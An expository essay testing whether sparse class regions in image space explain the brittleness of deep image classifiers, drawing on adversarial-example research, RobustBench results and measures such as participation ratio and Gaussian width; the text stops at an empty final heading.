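# Whether sparse class representations in input space explain the brittleness of deep image classifiers

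## Image classifiers, image space and the failures to be explained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. A computer adjusts the settings of these calculations until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. The resulting networks label ordinary photographs very accurately. But anyone with access to such a network can take a photograph it labels correctly, change it so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and get a wrong label back. Researchers have known about this brittleness since 2013 and still disagree about its cause.

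Several proposed explanations are geometric. They represent an image as a point in a space and a class as a region of that space, and they attribute brittleness to the regions' size, shape or closeness to one another.

### Images as points, classes as regions

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales it to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark dataset with ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, a larger standard dataset, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). Classifiers commonly take in these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

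An image's pixel values, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a single point in D dimensions, where D is 3,072 or 150,528. The set of all such points is image space, a D-dimensional cube written [0,1]^D. It contains every possible photograph of a given size, as well as every image that depicts nothing. A point picked at random looks like television static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) set up their analysis in this cube in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

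A neural network is a function on this cube, built from neurons (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training aims to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network's answers on the training pictures are wrong. A computer repeatedly calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient) and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

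The last layer produces one score per class, z_1 to z_K, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, three classes with scores of 5, 2 and 1 get probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a network assigns even static to one of its classes unless its designers add a "none of these" class. A ten-class network therefore divides image space into ten class regions, each containing every point that gets a particular label, however low its probability. The confident region of a class is the smaller set of points where the probability exceeds some threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues set at 0.9.

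### Three failures

The best-known failure is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took a correctly labelled image x and a wrong label, and looked for the shortest change r such that x + r gets that wrong label and stays inside the cube. The exact shortest change is hard to find, so they used a standard optimisation routine to keep both the length of the change and the loss for the wrong label small. They found a small change that produced the wrong label for every image they tried, both on small networks for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per coordinate, less than two of the 255 brightness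 steps.

Random changes do far less harm than directed ones. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with directed changes of about 0.063 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. The directed changes also carried over between networks. Images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons caused a 20.3% error rate in a separately trained one with layers of 100, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors.

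Image classifiers make errors even without an attacker, when an image is noisy, blurred or foggy, or comes from a camera unlike those used for the training set. Two benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply such corruptions at graded severities, and *RobustBench*, a public scoreboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the results. An ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly drops to 73.46% on the corrupted ones, and an ordinary ImageNet network drops from 76.72% to 39.48%. Methods designed to handle corruptions recover much of the lost accuracy, with top scores of 92.78% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.55% on ImageNet-C. More training data and larger models also help, though slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers six kinds of alteration, including corruptions and changes of artistic style, and finds that ten times more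 training data lowers the rate of successful attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger lowers it by about 13.4%.

Hardening a network against adversarial examples can make it worse at classifying images corrupted by fog. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three hardened ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Hardening does help when results are averaged over all the corruptions, so failures on adversarial examples and on corrupted images are related. But they are clearly different, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

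The last failure is a confident label for a meaningless image. Salvatore and colleagues produce such images by starting from random static and repeatedly adjusting the pixels slightly in whatever direction raises the probability of "cat", until it passes 0.9. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like static to a person. These images differ from adversarial examples because they have no original photograph, no correct label and no limit on the size of the change, although the computation that produces them is much the same.

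### How small is a small change

Calling a change "slight" requires a way to measure it. Write δ for the list of changes to the coordinates. Two measures dominate the literature:

- The L-infinity length is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δ_i|.
- The L2 length is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ_1² + … + δ_D²).

The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per coordinate. A change within this limit has its maximum L2 length when all 3,072 coordinates move by the full amount. That length is (8/255) × √3,072, which is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. The usual limit for ImageNet is half as large, 4/255, but the maximum L2 length is about 6.09 because the images have many more coordinates.

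Researchers also test CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 limit of 0.5. This limit allows a change of only 2.3 brightness steps per coordinate if the change is spread evenly, but 127 steps if it is confined to a single coordinate. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, and a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which limit was used.

Adversarial changes are short compared with the typical distance between points in the cube. Salvatore and colleagues note that the expected squared distance between two random points is D/6. For CIFAR-10 that is 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6, or thirteen times the longest change that the 8/255 limit allows. For ImageNet the ratio is about 26.

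### Attacks, defences and the current record

Most modern attacks use projected gradient steps. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, moves every coordinate by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the answer worse, pulls back any coordinate that has gone past the limit, and repeats. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one step reads

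δ_t = proj( δ_(t−1) + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size, L the loss at the current altered image, and proj the pulling back.

Adversarial training uses the attack as a defence. For each batch of training pictures, the computer runs the attack and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Training therefore minimises the worst loss within the limit rather than the loss on the original picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

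Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest tested attack within the limit. Nobody can search the whole neighbourhood of an image, so a measured value is an upper bound, and weak attacks have often made poor defences look good. An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists several published CIFAR-10 defences with about 90% clean accuracy but robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

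Those low scores come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined projected-gradient attacks with different losses, one searches for the nearest point with a different label, and the last makes random changes to square patches without using gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the test researchers widely consider the most reliable. RobustBench applies it to every entry and excludes designs that merely obstruct gradient-based attacks, for example by adding randomness. It also accepts attacks built for a particular model if they lower the score.

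An ordinary network scores 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which means that AutoAttack finds an image the network mislabels within the limit of every test image. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%. It is a large network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. On ImageNet, the top entry scores 59.68%, but Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% with a model that RobustBench's table leaves out. That model has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion web images.

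| Benchmark and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarially trained, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
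| ImageNet, 4/255 | best on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | billion-parameter network | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

These records date from 2024 and appear to be current in late 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) checked all 186 hardened models in RobustBench's four main tracks and found none newer than 2024. Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28%, but RobustBench's table lists it at 73.10%, probably because a later, stronger attack lowered the score. Papers from November 2026 still use the same tests and the same generation of networks. The strongest ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a small network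 trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training, slightly above the best earlier method of that kind.

Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and Bunzel finds that robust networks fall short of this by 12.0 and 17.9 percentage points on average. Some of that gap comes from comparing older designs with newer ones. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the gap is 7.6 and 8.5 points.

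The 73.71% figure means that the network misses 26.3% of the attacked images, but it gets 6.3% of the images wrong before any attack, and some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of Bartoldson's team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team set aside 727 of them as invalid because the original object had become unrecognisable or the picture now plainly showed something else. Assuming people would have labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, so even a network as good as a person could not get close to 100% on this test. The exact number is uncertain because it relies on only three human judges, all from the same laboratory. Still, a limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough, on pictures this small, for some attacks to change the true class.

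With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.49% and people about 96.46%, so those images don't account for most of the gap. Closing it with more computing power alone looks infeasible, because the team extrapolates that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

For practically every photograph that an ordinary network labels correctly, the class region ends within a distance of 1.74 in some direction, while longer random steps usually stay inside it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets, hard to hit by chance and easy to find by optimisation. This description fits, but it doesn't explain why the pockets exist. According to the sparsity thesis, the learned class regions occupy so little of image space that a short step leaves them. The large-region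 explanation is that confident regions fill so much of the space that every image lies close to a wrong one. Other accounts attribute adversarial examples to the shape of the boundaries, the scarcity of training data, or the features that networks learn. Which geometric fact about the learned classes, if any, explains adversarial examples, and does it also explain the errors on fogged photographs and the confident labels for static?

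## What it means for a class to occupy a small part of image space

Whether a network's "cat" class takes up too little of image space depends on which images belong to the class and how one measures the space they take up. For example, a set can contain almost none of image space and still lie very close to nearly every point in it.

### Three sets of images for one class

The natural class set for "cat" consists of the images that people would recognise as a cat, regardless of how any network classifies them. The class region consists of the images that a particular network labels "cat", and the confident region consists of those to which the network assigns a "cat" probability above a threshold.

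An adversarial example made from a cat photograph is in the natural class set for cats but outside the network's cat region. Static that the network confidently labels "cat" is in the confident region but outside the natural class set. Both failures are mismatches between two sets, and we can't tell from either one which set is larger.

The set of natural images in a class has no sharp boundary. *Recomposed realities* (2025) reports that a natural image can be defined as any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, or as a member of a set whose statistics resemble those to which human vision has adapted. But people also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint static added, even though no camera produced that image. If the class includes everything people recognise as a cat, it includes a small block of near-copies around each cat photograph, extending in all 3,072 directions.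 Researchers usually measure collections of photographs, so the published dimensions of "natural images" apply only to photographs, not to everything people can recognise.

Class regions have to fill the whole cube, since every point gets a label. The boundaries between them are surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) notes, so they have no volume. With ten classes the average region therefore has exactly one tenth of the volume, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it has one thousandth. Training can make one region tiny only if others are larger, so it can't make all ten small at once.

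This constraint does not apply to confident regions, because points where no class reaches the threshold belong to none of them. The size of these regions depends on the threshold. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, mostly use 50%, which guarantees that the class is also the network's label. Salvatore and colleagues lower their usual 90% to 80% for ImageNet. They note that ordinary networks often assign correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of 95% or more, but that robust networks assign them only 60–70%. At a threshold of 90%, the confident regions of a robust network therefore exclude most of the photographs it labels correctly.

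A confident region can also shrink while every label stays the same. If the network's designer halves all its scores, the 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier softmax example become 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The top class doesn't change, but its probability drops from 93.6% to 73.6%, so the image leaves the 90% region. This change neither creates nor removes adversarial examples. The size of a confident region therefore depends partly on how far apart the network's scores are, as well as on where its boundaries are.

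So "small" can sensibly describe one class region compared with the others, a confident region at a stated threshold, or either of these compared with the natural class set. In the last case, it might mean that the region has less volume than the natural class set or that it fails to cover part of that set, which can happen even when the region is vastly larger.

### Four measures of size

The cube of all possible images has volume 1, so the volume fraction of a class region is the probability that a random point in the cube falls in it. We can estimate this fraction by giving the network random static and counting the labels, but a million samples will usually miss a region with a volume of one billionth.

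Natural class sets are far too small for this method. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around the images of each class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most independently. To get enough samples, they added flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies, for at least 30,000 images per class. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or about 10^−1067. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a cube with sides of 0.45, nearly half the width of image space in every direction, has about the same volume.

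The **effective dimension** of a set measures how many independent directions it extends in appreciably. The simplest candidate is the linear dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the set, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a flat sheet. But Fort and colleagues point out that moving a single point by an arbitrarily small amount can change the linear dimension, and that any set with some volume, however little, has the full 3,072.

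The participation ratio is less fragile. It starts from a sample of points and finds D perpendicular directions along which the sample varies without correlation. If the variances along them are λ_1 to λ_D, then

d_PR = (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio is 20 when twenty variances are equal and the rest are zero, and 3,072 when all 3,072 variances are equal. A few dominant directions lower it sharply. If one variance is 100 and the other 3,071 are each 1, the ratio is only about 769 even though the set extends in every direction, so a low value doesn't prove that a set is flat.

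Salvatore and colleagues find a participation ratio of about 10 for single CIFAR-10 classes, whereas Fort and colleagues give 260 for the same photographs. The higher figure doesn't fit the formula above, because Fort's team also finds that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98 / 0.9², or 121. They may have used a different version of the formula, so the value of 10 is safer.

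The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses distances between sample points instead of variances. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from the fact that the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. For each point, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points have roughly even density over such short distances, the share of points with a ratio below μ is

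F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. To estimate d, one computes all the ratios, sorts them, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimate. For a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the method gives 2.01, so the sheet's curvature has little effect on the estimate.

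The estimated dimension of a set depends on how densely the points cover it. Facco and colleagues added very faint noise in 20 other directions to points on a flat plane. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added points, because neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. Salvatore's team warns that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, and that too few samples make the estimate too low, so they treat their values for networks as lower bounds.

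Preprocessing also changes the estimate. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), two related estimators give 24.9 and 45.0 dimensions for ImageNet's koala photographs, but 72.2 and 70.0 after contrast normalisation. All four figures are far smaller than the number of pixels, so they still support the broad claim that photographs have few effective dimensions. But a precise figure such as "20-dimensional" needs to be reported with its estimator and preprocessing.

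Intrinsic dimension does not measure how large a set is. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties that any sensible estimator should have, one of which is that the estimate stays the same when the whole set is scaled up or down uniformly. For example, a cube the size of a pinhead and a cube the size of a house are both three-dimensional.

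**Gaussian width.** This measure combines the number of directions in which a set extends with how far it extends in them. Draw a random direction g, a list of D independent numbers from the standard bell curve, and find how far the set T reaches along it. The Gaussian width is the average over many draws:

w(T) = E[ max over x in T of (g_1 x_1 + … + g_D x_D) ]

According to *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016), this quantity is about √D/2 times the ordinary width of the set averaged over all directions. *Estimation in high dimensions* (Vershynin, 2014) defines it without the factor of one half, so its values are twice as large.

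For sets inside a ball of radius 1, the square of the width also serves as an effective dimension. Unlike the linear dimension, it changes only slightly when the set changes slightly. Fort and colleagues adapt it to class regions by choosing a starting image and projecting the region onto a unit sphere around it, which keeps only each point's direction from that image. They define the region's effective dimension as the squared width of this projection. For a flat n-dimensional subspace, the result is n. For other sets it depends on the starting image, so they average over many starting images.

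Finite sets of points always score low on this measure. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training photographs, and 5,000 points in a unit ball can't have a squared width above 2 × ln 5,000, or about 17, however they are arranged. Fort's team reports 4.5 for such classes. If the team calculated this from the photographs alone, the value was certain to be low, so it is weak evidence of how varied cats are.

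The **distance from a typical point** is the distance from a random image, or from a photograph of something else, to the nearest point of the set. This measure bears most directly on adversarial examples, because an attacker can move an image only a limited distance. For the large-region explanation, the relevant distance is from an image to a wrong region, while for the sparsity thesis it is from an image inside the correct region to that region's edge. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that a set's dimension alone is not enough to calculate the distance to it. In their simplified model, which treats a confident region as an ellipsoid, the distance also depends on the ellipsoid's radii.

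### A box and a slice

Simple shapes in the CIFAR-10 cube, where D = 3,072, show how much these measures can differ. The first is a box with sides of 0.99, centred in the cube, which contains every image whose coordinates all lie between 0.005 and 0.995. Its volume is 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14, so a random image has almost no chance of falling inside.

Nearly every random image is nevertheless very close to it. On average, only 1% of the coordinates, about 31, lie outside the permitted range, each by at most 0.005. The average squared distance per coordinate is 0.01³/12, which adds up to 0.000256 over 3,072 coordinates, so the root-mean-square distance is 0.016. An attacker working within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can move an image up to 1.74, about a hundred times as far.

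If 20 coordinates vary freely and all the others are fixed at 0.5, the middle of the range, the result is a flat 20-dimensional slice through the centre of the cube, with a volume of zero. A random image differs from this slice in 3,052 coordinates, each contributing 1/12 to the average squared distance, so the root-mean-square distance is √(3,052/12), or about 15.9. The distance to the single grey image at the centre is 16.0, so letting 20 coordinates vary barely reduces the distance.

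The table adds three more shapes, with distances calculated in the same way.

| Set of images | Volume | Participation ratio | Gaussian width | Distance from a random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cube (one coordinate below 0.5) | 0.5 | 3,071 | 1,225 | 0.20 |
| Centred box, side 0.99 | 4 × 10^−14 | 3,072 | 1,213 | 0.016 |
| Centred box, side 0.5 | 2 × 10^−925 | 3,072 | 613 | 5.7 |
| Centred box, side 0.001 | 10^−9216 | 3,072 | 1.2 | 16.0 |
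| Slice with 20 free coordinates | 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 15.9 |

Half the cube has more than ten trillion times the volume of the 0.99 box, yet it is about thirteen times as far from a random image. In high dimensions, a set with a large volume must be close to most points, an effect called concentration of measure, but a set with a small volume can be close to them too. Natural class sets and many conceivable confident regions have so little volume that volume alone is almost no guide to how close they are. Dimension can also mislead, since the box with sides of 0.001 has the full 3,072 dimensions but is as far from a random image as a single point is. Gaussian width does better here because it separates the two sets that are close to everything from the two that are far away.

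A typical point inside the 0.99 box has to move only about 0.00016 to leave it, because one of its 3,072 coordinates is almost sure to be near its limit. A typical point in half the cube has to move 0.25 to cross the dividing surface. The box is therefore easier both to enter and to leave than the half-cube.

Real class regions are surely less tidy than boxes, and irregular shapes further weaken the link between volume and closeness. Vershynin describes a typical high-dimensional convex set as a compact bulk that holds most of the volume and long, thin tentacles that hold very little. One of his examples is the set of points whose coordinates, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside this set has a radius of 0.018, while the set's tips are at a distance of 1 from its centre. A class region could similarly extend thin tentacles towards photographs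 of other classes while adding almost no volume.

### Other things called sparse

The word "sparse" has several other meanings in robustness research. A sparse perturbation, for example, alters only a few pixels, possibly by a lot. In that phrase, "sparse" describes the attacker's change rather than the size of the class region.

Sparse coding describes an image as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed list, with the coefficients of all the other patterns set to zero. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, used this as a defence for handwritten digits, keeping the largest 3% of the coefficients and discarding the rest before classification. Under their strongest attack, accuracy rose from 8.87% to 84.04%, though they tested only attacks of their own design and one simple standard attack. Such short descriptions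 imply that natural images form a small set in the sense of Gaussian width, but we can't infer from them how much of image space a network assigns to each class.

Sparseness can also describe the network itself, when few of its weights differ from zero or few of its neurons respond to a given image. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites several studies in which sparser weights or activations made networks more robust to adversarial examples. These results don't contradict the sparsity thesis, which concerns the extent of class regions in image space rather than activity inside the network. The paper's own experiments concern class selectivity, which is high when individual neurons respond mainly to one class. Reducing it raised a network's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but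 made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples.

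## The argument from small class regions to brittleness

No publication appears to set out the sparsity thesis as a complete argument. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) come closest in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they write that image classifiers "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". A manifold is a line, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that may curve through image space. But they attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. If every coordinate changes slightly in the direction that favours a wrong class, thousands of tiny effects add up to a large change in the score.

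Later works repeat the remark with minor changes. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) describes networks as correct only near the "small manifold" of training data, replacing "thin" with "small". KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019), written for general readers, says that models work on very few of their possible inputs and that a small change easily moves an image to a point unlike anything in the network's training data. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, come closest to a multi-step argument, tracing both adversarial examples and poor results on unfamiliar datasets to the sparseness of natural images. However, they argue that networks treat image space as if natural images filled it, which would make the learned regions too large.

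The following argument is therefore a reconstruction:

1. The images that people would recognise as belonging to a class fill a tiny part of image space.
2. Training shapes a network's labels only near the training images, so the learned class region is small too.
3. The members of a small region lie near its edge.
4. A slight attack can therefore push an image out of its region, and so can ordinary variation such as fog or a different camera.

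The natural class set certainly has a tiny volume. Suppose, generously, that people still recognised a photograph after any change of up to 0.25 in each coordinate. The recognisable versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph would form a box with sides of at most 0.5 and a volume below 10^−924. A trillion such boxes would fill less than 10^−912 of image space.

But people's own categories occupy equally small regions of input space, and the changes that fool networks don't fool people. Small natural classes can even help robustness, because the gaps between them leave room for wide margins. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) studies attacks that change only a few of an image's pixel values. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in sets of small volume, and that one does exist if the concentration is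 strong enough and the sets are well separated.

### What training does to the size of a region

Every training image has a large gap around it that contains no other training image. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) pointed out that training on such isolated points does not make a network's output vary smoothly over short distances. Fan and Yezzi call training "zero-constrained" because the loss restricts the network's outputs only on the training images. They fitted a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and training on 40,000 points near the jump gave a different curve from training on 40,000 points near the two ends. In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021), Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues base a separate explanation on these gaps, one that concerns sparse data rather than sparse learned classes.

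It doesn't follow that the learned class is small. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for an image x with the correct label y is

L = −ln p(y | x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z_y))

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes c. Training lowers the average of L over the training images. A cat photograph raises the "cat" score at that point and lowers the other scores, while a dog photograph lowers the "cat" score where the dog photograph lies. The average contains no term for the volume of a region, and none for the network's output on static. The loss is the same whether the cat region stops just beyond the last cat photograph or continues to a corner of the cube. Since every point must receive some label, the empty space has to go to one of the classes.

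Lowering the loss tends to enlarge the confident regions. Doubling all of a network's scores enlarges these regions and halving the scores shrinks them, but neither changes any label. Once a network labels its training images correctly, doubling the scores also lowers the loss. In the softmax example, doubling the scores of 5, 2 and 1 lowers the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 and raises the top probability to 99.7%. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, counteracts this growth.

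Near-linearity has a similar effect. In a linear classifier, moving twice as far from the boundary between two classes doubles the difference between their scores. With only two classes, differences of 2, 4 and 8 give the higher-scoring class probabilities of 88%, 98% and 99.97%. Confidence therefore rises as an image moves away from all the training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving networks random noise from a standard normal distribution. They counted any class probability above 50% as an error, because noise belongs to no class. An ordinary handwritten-digit network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network made it on 93.4%, with an average confidence of 84.4%. About half of the CIFAR-10 errors were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Yet a single gradient step made the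 network classify the noise as "truck" every time, so a class region that random samples never land in can still be close to all of them.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, found similar overreach in adversarially trained networks. Starting from faint noise, they took 100 gradient steps towards each class and obtained mostly unrecognisable images that the networks labelled with 100% confidence. They recommend strong weight decay and similar restrictions to shrink the space that a network labels confidently, which would be the wrong remedy if small class regions caused brittleness.

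Fan and Yezzi shrank the object-class regions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by adding an eleventh class for random noise. If a network learns this class well, the class fills nearly all of image space by volume, and the ten object classes share the small remainder. In twelve comparisons with uniform noise, accuracy on ordinary test photographs rose eleven times, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and fell once, by 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to make no errors on random noise without losing accuracy on clean images. Neither result concerns attacks, but both suggest that a network can still recognise photographs when its object classes occupy very little of image space.

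Radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design, have small confident regions by construction, because they assign a high probability to a class only near a stored central point. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on handwritten digits with a change of 0.25 per pixel. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes. An ordinary deep network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly and cope badly with ordinary transformations of an image. In this case, small confident regions went with poor generalisation, which fits the sparsity thesis, and with less confident errors under attack, which does not.

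### Thickness is what matters

The claim that members of a small region lie near its edge confuses volume with thickness. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius r has the volume

V = π^1536 · r^3072 / 1536!

A ball of volume 1 has a radius of about 13.4. A ball with 10^−100 of that volume has a radius of about 12.5, only 7% less, because volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power 3,072. The distance from the smaller ball's centre to its surface is still seven times the length of the largest change that the 8/255 limit allows.

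Of all shapes with a given volume, the ball has the interior point farthest from the boundary. A region's volume therefore sets an upper limit on how far its deepest point can be from the boundary, but no lower limit. The upper limit is below 1.74, the length of that longest change, only when the volume is less than about 10^−2727.

Neither ball fits inside the cube, whose faces are only 0.5 from its centre, but small boxes do. The images that differ from one photograph by at most 8/255 in every coordinate form a box that fills about 10^−3694 of image space. A cat region made of such boxes around a trillion cat photographs would fill only about 10^−3682 of the space. Yet no attack within the 8/255 limit could change the label of any of those photographs, as long as no box overlaps one from another class. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*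 proposes a working classifier with regions of roughly this kind, each a union of boxes.

Large regions, meanwhile, can be thin exactly where the photographs are. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, and that a flat boundary is enough. In a simplified version of their argument, let a be a quantity that equals −0.5 for all images of one class and +0.5 for all images of the other. Let b be an off-manifold direction, one along which natural images don't vary, so that b is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of a + kb labels every natural image correctly for any k. The distance from each image to the boundary is

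0.5 / √(1 + k²)

This is 0.5 when k is 0, but only 0.05 when k is 10. Tilting the boundary makes the classifier ten times as fragile without reducing its accuracy, and each class can still have half of the space.

The example also explains why random noise does so little harm. A random step in 3,072 dimensions typically moves an image only about 1/55 of the step's length in any given direction, so it would need a length of about 2.8 to cover the distance of 0.05.

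*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a more general argument. To resist every change up to a given length, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of that radius around the data manifold. The tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, even though the manifold may have only about 20. After ordinary training, a classifier can be right on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube. This argument is better than the original because it depends on the correctly labelled region being thin in directions along which photographs hardly vary, not on the region's total size.

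Two experiments on training with noise give conflicting evidence on this argument. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial image task with almost unlimited training data. Keeping the attacks on the data manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and thickening the manifold by adding Gaussian noise during training had a similar effect. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with random noise as large as the attack, the classifiers still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% without noise. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise rarely points towards the nearest boundary, so it may thicken a region effectively only when training data are plentiful.

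One theorem seems to support the original claim about small regions, but it can't account for a robust accuracy of zero at the usual limit. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove that in any class containing at most half of all possible images, nearly every member is close to an image outside the class. For 32 by 32 colour images with 256 brightness levels, their formula gives an L2 distance of at most about 3.7 for 99% of the members and 2.1 for half of them, and both bounds exceed the 1.74 that the usual limit allows. The bounds are also the same whether the class contains half of all possible images or a billionth of them.

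More importantly, the theorem counts all members of a class equally, and photographs are a tiny fraction of them. In the ball of volume 1, a randomly chosen point is on average 0.004 from the surface, while the centre is 13.4 away. Photographs could likewise lie far from the boundary of their class. Dai and Gifford note that the theorem applies equally to a person sorting images on a screen. University of Maryland researchers summarise a related theorem that weights images by how often they occur in the class. Its guarantee that adversarial examples exist becomes weaker as the class becomes more concentrated, whereas the sparsity thesis needs it to become stronger.

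### Pockets of error

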